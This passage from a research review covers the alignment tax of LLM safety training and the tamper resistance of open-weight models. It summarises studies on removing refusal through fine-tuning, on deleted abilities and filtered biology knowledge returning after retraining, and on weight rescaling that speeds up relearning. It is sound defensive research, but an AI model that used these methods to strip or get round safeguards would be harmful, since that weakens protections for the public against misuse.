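| Weights averaged | 73.4 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 69.9 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 64.8 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Projection recovered nearly all of the lost instruction following with almost no loss of safety. Averaging the trained model's weights with the original's, which shrinks the whole update without changing its direction, recovered less instruction following and reduced safety much more. The benefit of projection therefore comes from the direction of the update as well as its size.

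Sun and colleagues summarise their results as an average gain, which rose from 33.98% to 42.74% in this comparison. That figure averages relative changes across ten benchmarks, and about 86% of the improvement comes from SimpleQA rising from 0.53% to 3.03%, so the individual scores are a better guide. Projection didn't protect MMLU, which ended up slightly lower than after plain training. On Llama-3.1-8B, projection raised IFEval from 43.3 to 57.7, still well short of the original 67.3, and lowered the WildChat safety score from 59.4 to 45.8.

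Experiments with DPO alone on the Qwen model confirm the limits of the first-order argument. Protecting only the helpfulness gradient left the SimpleQA score at 1.9, compared with 3.2 when protecting only the truthfulness gradient. Never recomputing the references gave a score of 1.5, no better than without projection. Noise in the references seems to have mattered less, since 50 examples per reference worked about as well as 200.

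According to the theory, a projected step should never gain more safety than the original step, but projection raised the StrongREJECT score after DPO from 63.6 to 72.6. Curvature may explain this, or the projected updates may generalise better to new harmful requests. Either way, removing a first-order conflict doesn't fully explain the final scores.

### Protecting activations instead of gradients

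Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a stricter constraint. They run general text through the model and collect the inputs to each weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. They then allow only updates $\Delta$ with $\Delta K = 0$, so that

$$(W+\Delta)K = WK.$$

If this held exactly in every matrix, the model would process those texts exactly as before, however large the update. Real activations use almost every direction a little, so Niu and colleagues treat the least-used directions as unused, and the protection is only approximate. The method can work only if harmful requests produce activations in directions that ordinary text barely uses. In the study of a small network trained on an artificial language, such a pattern appeared after ordinary safety training.

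Reinforcement learning with the null-space method, using a safety classifier for the reward, reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3-8B from 7.5% to 0.2% on HarmBench and from 34% to 17% on SORRY-Bench. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 64%, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 75% to 76%. DPO on safety data lowered the SORRY-Bench rate to 15%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 63%. Zhang and colleagues' combined ranking preserved skill just as well as the null-space method, but 4.2% of HarmBench requests and 30% of SORRY-Bench requests still succeeded.

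Some of this was to be expected, because the protected text included GSM8K problems. But it included no problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, and accuracy there also held up, at 27.1% compared with 27.6%. Niu and colleagues didn't use a benchmark designed to measure over-refusal, so their results are evidence about lost skill but not much evidence about refusals of harmless requests. AlpacaEval scores, which might reflect some over-refusal, fell by three points in Llama and not at all in Qwen2.5-7B.

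Increasing the amount of protected general text from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved skill better but made the models less safe, as we'd expect if a broader set of skills leaves fewer free directions. So whether safety is separable from general skill depends on how much of that skill a developer wants to keep.

The amount of safety gain lost to projection also varies between models. Cai and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with PCGrad, which projects only when gradients conflict. PCGrad kept about 96% of the safety gain in Llama-3.1-8B, 63% in Qwen2.5-7B and 39% in Mistral 7B. In the single-step formula, those fractions would correspond to cosines of about −0.2, −0.6 and −0.8. This conversion is rough because the scores measure behaviour at the end of training, but it suggests that the conflict is much stronger in Mistral than in Llama.

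Cai and colleagues also scored each attention head by how strongly its safety and utility gradients conflict and how much utility depends on it. Llama's average utility fell from 66.1% before training to 61.3% when they updated only the lowest-scoring quarter of heads, 56.0% when they updated only the highest-scoring quarter, and 36.8% when they updated all of them. The three trained versions were about equally safe. Updating a random quarter left utility at 57.8%, so most of the improvement over updating every head came from changing fewer heads, and choosing the lowest-scoring ones added 3.5 points.

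### The safety tax on reasoning models

The largest measured losses are in reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples. One set paired harmful requests with a short, fixed chain of thought and a direct refusal. The other, from the SafeChain dataset, had long chains of thought. The paper measured reasoning accuracy as the average across AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500.

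| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals made the model very safe, but it lost more reasoning ability than it had gained from reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But in their own results, LIMO, a similar 32-billion-parameter model, lost eight points on GPQA after training on SafeChain, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO didn't become safer, greater safety can't explain its lower score, which points to another cause.

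The wording of the training data could cause the tax. SafeChain came from a DeepSeek model, and when Huang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on it, the model lost only one point on GPQA, though it also became only slightly safer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having s1.1-7B reword the safety examples before it was trained on them.

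| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safe responses, original → own wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% → 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% → 98.4% |

The model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety before this training. Rewording the training examples recovered 77% of the lost reasoning performance for direct refusals, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1. The reworded examples still taught the model to refuse the same requests, so much of the loss must have come from learning an unfamiliar writing style. Rewording may also have replaced the fixed, short chain of thought, which would otherwise teach a reasoning model to stop thinking early. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples could produce effective refusals, so training on more may mostly add side effects.

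### Limiting the rank of the update

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the direct refusals and restricted the weight update. They trained reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the largest, full fine-tuning produced updates with a stable rank of 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it roughly measures how many directions account for most of the change. LoRA limited to a single direction per matrix made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and left reasoning in mathematics, science and code close to its original level. The safety tests didn't include jailbreaks.

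Their theory explains how training can destroy a skill that shares nothing with safety. Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and an old skill depends only on $x_1$, with $w_1 = 1$. The right answers for a new task depend only on $x_2$, but $x_1$ varies slightly at random across its examples. Any nonzero $w_1$ turns that variation into error, so full training eventually drives $w_1$ to zero and destroys the old skill, even though the two tasks use perpendicular inputs.

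In larger matrices, a limit on rank prevents this by leaving no capacity for such small corrections. Xue and Mirzasoleiman show that if the update has $m$ more directions than the new task needs, the loss on the old skill is at most about $m/d$ of its maximum, where $d$ is the stable rank of the old skill. With five surplus directions, the loss would be at most about 4% of the maximum for a skill with a stable rank of 118.5, the largest they simulated. But a skill that occupies only one or two directions could be lost completely.

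They argue that reasoning is the first kind of skill and instruction following the second. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for safety and measured instruction following, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. That model was also much smaller than the others, so its size may be the reason rather than the skill. But LoRA also did badly in Sun and colleagues' tests on instruction-tuned models, and higher-rank LoRA fine-tuning ruined Llama's arithmetic in Cai and colleagues' study, so a small update can still do a lot of damage.

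### What a low or high tax says about the internals

A low tax shows that some set of weights near the original combines refusal with the measured skills, but not that ordinary training finds those weights. When full fine-tuning and rank-one LoRA were used to train the same reasoning models on the same refusals, only LoRA kept most of the reasoning. A low tax also doesn't show that the original network kept refusal separate from those skills, because constrained training may have built a new, separate route for refusal.

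A high tax is even weaker evidence of entanglement. In the $x_1$ and $x_2$ example, skill is lost completely even though no features are shared, and Xie and colleagues removed most of one model's tax by changing only the wording of the data. The existence of a tax is therefore not enough to support earlier explanations of it, such as the shared neurons that patching revealed. Better evidence would come from methods that search for a separable solution and fail to find one. The closest example here is Mistral, where gradient projection preserved utility but lost 61% of the safety gain. However, that result comes from a single method, applied to one type of weight matrix in each attention head.

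The main gap in this evidence is model size. Huang and colleagues measured the tax at 32 billion parameters, but the projection studies stop at 8 billion and the low-rank study at 14 billion. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that alignment training lowered benchmark scores in their smaller models but slightly raised them in their larger ones. If larger networks have more free directions, projection should reduce capability less as models grow. Testing the same method on models from 8 to 70 billion parameters could check this.

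## What separability implies for tamper resistance

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain or edit them. If refusal is separable from skill, they can remove it and keep a capable model. But if the ability to produce harmful content is also separable, a developer can delete it before release so that an attacker can't recover it. Tests of open models support the first claim much better than the second. Attackers can remove refusal easily, deleted abilities tend to come back, and tying refusal to other functions hasn't yet made it hard to remove. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked best so far, but a recent study disputes that result.

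### The argument and its hidden assumption

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes the usual setup. The attacker has full access to the weights and a budget well below the cost of training a similar model from scratch. The safeguard must keep the model safe after the attack. It must also leave the model useful, since a developer could make any model tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with noise.

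Separability seems to make three predictions about this contest:

- A separable guardrail is cheap to remove, because the attacker loses no skill.
- A separable harmful ability is worth deleting, because the developer loses no skill.
- An entangled guardrail is expensive to remove, because the attacker damages the model's skill as well.

The third prediction assumes that attackers remove whole components, as researchers do in ablation and pruning. But fine-tuning can change each weight by any amount. Suppose a model refuses when $w_1 + w_2 > 1.5$ and can do arithmetic when $2w_1 + w_2 > 2.2$, and both weights start at 1. Setting either weight to zero ends both refusal and arithmetic, so removing a weight can't separate the two. Fine-tuning could easily lower $w_2$ to 0.4 instead, which gives sums of 1.4 and 2.4, ending refusal but leaving arithmetic intact.

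The second prediction has a similar gap. A developer may be able to delete an ability without reducing the model's other skills, but the deletion doesn't protect anyone if a little training restores the ability.

### Removing refusal from 21 open models

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily tampering removes refusal from 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used nine kinds of tampering, most of which retrain the model. For each model and kind of tampering, an automated search tried 40 versions of the attack. Among the versions that lowered accuracy on the MMLU-Pro knowledge benchmark by no more than a tenth, the researchers kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, which rates the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. The test therefore measures whether training can separate refusal from utility.

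Every model's worst score was above 0.74, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without special defences reached 0.86–0.90. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller test, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and the 8B version reached 0.83 under the same kind of attack.

Without the limit on lost utility, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, so its answers may have been of little use to anyone. The limit is approximate because the researchers used only 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, a one-tenth loss is 4.5 points, and the sampling error is about two points.

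Entanglement in the weight updates hasn't protected models either. Ponkshe and colleagues found harm and new mathematical skill entangled in Llama 2 7B's updates, yet a little harmful fine-tuning stops the chat version from refusing most harmful requests. Their result covers only certain directions, and an attacker's training can move the weights in any direction.

### Deleting an ability and getting it back

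Fine-tuning largely restored the harmful generation that Orgad and colleagues had pruned away. Proud and Fram tested whether other methods do better in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They required a method to remove one ability selectively, to withstand both fine-tuning and the removal of refusal directions, and to leave neighbouring skills intact. They used harmless topics and skills, such as geography, film directors and programming in Perl, as stand-ins for dangerous abilities, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method they tested met all three requirements.

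The Perl experiments show how the requirements conflict. When the researchers edited all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of Perl problems it could solve declined slowly at first, then fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps, which made it hard to stop at the right point. In three of five runs, the edit damaged the model's ability to write Bash, another scripting language, before it had removed enough Perl. The researchers then added Bash to the skills the method was supposed to protect, but the same thing happened in all five new runs.

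Editing a single layer worked much better. In all five runs, the model lost more than half of its Perl performance, while its success rates in Python and Bash fell by less than 10 percentage points each. But all five edited models regained at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples. The most selective deletion was very easy to undo, perhaps because the other 35 layers still held most of what the model needed for Perl.

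Some facts that seemed to be gone could still be recovered with a different kind of question. After the deepest edits to geography knowledge, models ranked the correct completion first only 47–60% of the time. But when asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate answer, they gave the true answer the highest probability of "yes" every time. These edits also did too much damage elsewhere.

A second geography test is less convincing. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159. When a weaker model supplied a list of possible answers that included the right one, the refusing model picked it 91% of the time. Across all 159 questions, it picked the right answer 84% of the time, but taking the weaker model's most common answer would have scored 85%. We can't tell how much the refusing model contributed.

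Proud and Fram also tried four methods that locate the weights or features behind the target before editing them. None clearly beat editing without that step. One made models harder to retrain, but so did several edits to randomly chosen features.

Perl is a demanding test because it has so much in common with Python and Bash. Harmful generation may be easier to isolate than Perl, particularly in larger models. Recovery looks like the more general problem, since it happened in both studies.

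The precision of the saved weights can also distort these tests. Developers often train at high precision and release weights at lower precision, which rounds away very small changes. After the gentlest retraining, this rounding erased 82% of the recovered Perl performance, but after stronger retraining it erased almost none. A safeguard tested only with gentle retraining may therefore look more durable than it is.

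### Tying refusal to harm recognition

Some defences try to create entanglement. The training method in *HARC* couples the harm-recognition and refusal directions, so that a jailbreak can't easily suppress one and leave the other active. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the end of the user's request and the harm direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the coupling loss is

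$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $m$ is a target level. If $m$ were 0.5, a request with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would have a loss of 0.4, and training would raise the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive signal. A similar loss covers the first 32 tokens of the response, and other terms teach refusals and keep ordinary answers close to the original model's.

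The table compares HARC with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The first column is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, averaged over four jailbreaks. The last column is roughly how many harmful training examples it took to undo the defence.

| Model | Harmfulness under jailbreaks | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Examples to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 11% | |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.16 | 24% | 160 |
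| HARC | 0.09 | 4% | 160 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.12 | 11% | 400 |
| RepBend | 0.08 | 88% | not undone |

HARC gave the best balance of safety and usefulness against jailbreaks in this group, and average scores for knowledge, reasoning, code and conversation stayed about the same. But it was no harder to undo with fine-tuning than ordinary refusal training. Its designers aimed only to resist attacks through prompts, and they report the fine-tuning result as a limitation.

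HARC also raised the cosine between the harm and refusal directions in the layers it trained. By the geometric test, the two functions became more entangled, yet the guardrail was no more durable. One reason is that someone who wants harmful answers doesn't need the model to recognise harm or to refuse, so they lose nothing by breaking the link between the two. *HARC* attributes the result to the method changing only a small subspace, which preserves the model's skills but leaves little for an attacker to reverse.

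The other two methods in the table change activations more broadly. Circuit breakers push the activations for harmful text away from their original values, and they resisted tampering for longer. RepBend never failed, but it refuses nearly everything, so the test is a poor measure of its durability.

To deter an attacker from removing refusal, a developer would have to tie it to something the attacker wants to keep. Proud and Fram propose binding refusal into the computations that a model needs for its tasks, so that removing one damages the other. They haven't tested this yet.

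### Training against simulated tampering

TAR, the method that Tamirisa and colleagues introduced, tries to make retraining itself more expensive. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked version has become.
3. Change the original weights so that the same attack would do less harm, while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text about the same.

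If $\theta$ is the original weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack, TAR minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term measures safety after the attack, averaged over many attacks, and the second protects the model's ordinary skills. Calculating exactly how the attacked weights depend on the original ones would take a lot of compute, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates how the attacked weights should change and applies that change to the original weights.

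The choice of safety loss made a large difference. When TAR was set to make the attacker's training loss high, that loss rose for the first few steps of the attack and then fell quickly. When TAR was instead set to make the attacked model as uncertain as possible about dangerous subjects, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

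Later evaluations found much less resistance. Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR version of Llama 3 8B that TAR's developers released. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but before any attack its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR therefore added some tamper resistance, but with a very large alignment tax.

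Hossain and colleagues also applied TAR and six other defences to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two. Two of the other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to 7–9% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. Booster, for example, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it against that attack. Such defences may therefore help prevent accidental damage even if they can't stop a determined attacker.

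In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested TAR on restricted biology knowledge instead of refusal. They retrained a protected Llama-3.1-8B at five different learning rates. At the lowest, its accuracy was only 31% after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps, compared with 10 to 30 for the unprotected model. TAR slowed the attack, but an attacker who tries several learning rates loses little time.

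### Never teaching the knowledge

All of these defences start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A list of keywords flagged documents. The strictest filter dropped everything flagged, about 8% of the main training documents, while a more selective version used a classifier to return some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

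O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions that require related expertise. The filtered models scored poorly on it and showed no loss of unrelated skill. They resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps, which the researchers say is more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison, partly because earlier studies had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

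This is an unusually strong form of separation because the model never learned the dangerous material. An attacker also has more work to do, since they have to teach the model the subject instead of recovering existing knowledge. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the model's training data, so a well-funded attacker could train on far more and still spend much less than a new model would cost.

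Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breakers helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised facts. It would probably do less to stop a model from writing a threatening letter, which takes very little special knowledge.

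### Whether missing information guarantees resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that a model's lack of knowledge about a subject doesn't guarantee that it will learn the subject slowly. They use mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. With perfect filtering, the weights reveal nothing about the excluded documents, but other training may have given the model most of what it needs to learn the same subject quickly.

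A model whose answers reveal nothing about the right ones can still be one gradient step away from getting them all right, as a very small example proves. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always $x$, and the model answers $ax$. When $a = 0$, the model answers 0 for either input. The loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, so a single gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1 and makes every answer right. The model learns this fast because it already has the feature it needs, $x$.

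Learning speed also depends on which numbers represent the model. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $uv$. It behaves identically with $u = v = 1$ and with $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $uv$, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the product by about

$$-\eta\,g\,(u^2 + v^2),$$

which is $-2\eta g$ for the first version and about $-100\eta g$ for the second. The second version learns 50 times as fast, although no test of its behaviour could tell the two apart.

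The researchers applied this idea to the released models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled some of the weights without changing the models' answers, then trained each version on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 69% | 60% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 62% | 43% |
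| Filtered | 59% | 45% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn fast | 69% | 54% |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the questions used in training, and it gave the unfiltered model resistance similar to the filtered one's. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the reported tamper resistance is just an artefact of how the weights represent the model.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. On new questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the fast filtered model was still six points behind the ordinary unfiltered one, although three runs are too few to be sure of the gap. The comparison also speeds up only the filtered model. The researchers themselves argue that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version an attacker can reach, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of both models. Training for 293 steps on benchmark questions is also a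 very different attack from training for 10,000 steps on text about the subject.

The retest shows that slow recovery under one attack does not guarantee slow recovery under another. Rosati and colleagues limit their formal claim to such guarantees and accept that filtering and deletion can still slow an attacker.

### How far a defender can slow training

A defender might try to make learning slow in every version an attacker could reach. In the earlier study of convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues examine what that would take. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients can get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss in about

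$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\epsilon}}$$

steps. Here $d$ is the distance from the current weights to the best ones for the attacker's task, and $L$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance doubles the number of steps, as does making the curvature four times as sharp.

Distance is hard to increase, because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for a wide range of tasks. The remaining option is curvature, and the researchers built a defence that increases it enormously without changing the model's answers. When strong enough, the defence made ordinary fine-tuning fail in language and image models. It also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes much of the reason to release the weights.

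Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands a defence of this kind can undo it by enlarging the model. In a test on a small language model, the attacker had to enlarge it to about four times its original size, or about ten times when the defence was made 100 times stronger. This requirement might stop an amateur, but not a government. They therefore recommend such defences only for safety, which means preventing accidents, and not for security against deliberate attack.

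*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a component that stops harmful examples from changing the layers before it. The method assumes that the attacker can't delete, bypass or retrain this component. The guardrail is separable by design, so the protection depends on whatever keeps it in place.

### Location and distance

Tamper resistance depends on distance, meaning how far training has to move the weights to remove a function or bring it back. Probing, ablation and pruning give evidence about location, meaning which activations or weights the function depends on now. Location is a poor guide to distance, but much of the original argument treats the two as one property.

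Suppose $s$ is a model's refusal score and $\nabla s$ is its gradient with respect to the weights. The smallest change in the weights that lowers $s$ by $m$ has a length of about

$$\frac{m}{\lVert\nabla s\rVert}.$$

If $s$ is the value of one weight, that weight has to move by $m$. If $s$ is the sum of 10,000 weights, each has to move by $m/10{,}000$, and the Euclidean length of the whole change is $m/100$. Refusal in the second model is much harder to cut out, because no single weight matters much, but a smaller change to the weights is enough to train it away. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why spreading a guardrail through a model doesn't necessarily protect it from being trained away.

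The experiments also show a mismatch between how precisely a change can be located and how long it lasts. In the single-layer Perl edits, the researchers knew exactly where the change was, and eight examples undid half of it. Circuit breakers and TAR made broader changes that lasted somewhat longer, though TAR also removed much of the model's skill. The filtered models, which have no stored knowledge to locate, resisted ordinary fine-tuning the longest. Even for these models, the rescaling results show that the training needed to undo the protection can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

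Researchers could test whether separability predicts tamper resistance in the Qwen2.5 chat models, where harmful generation becomes more separable from general skill as size increases from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They could prune harmful generation from each model and count how many training examples restore it, tuning the retraining separately for each model and limiting the loss of utility. If the number of examples rose with separability, the location of harmful generation would be a useful guide to tamper resistance.
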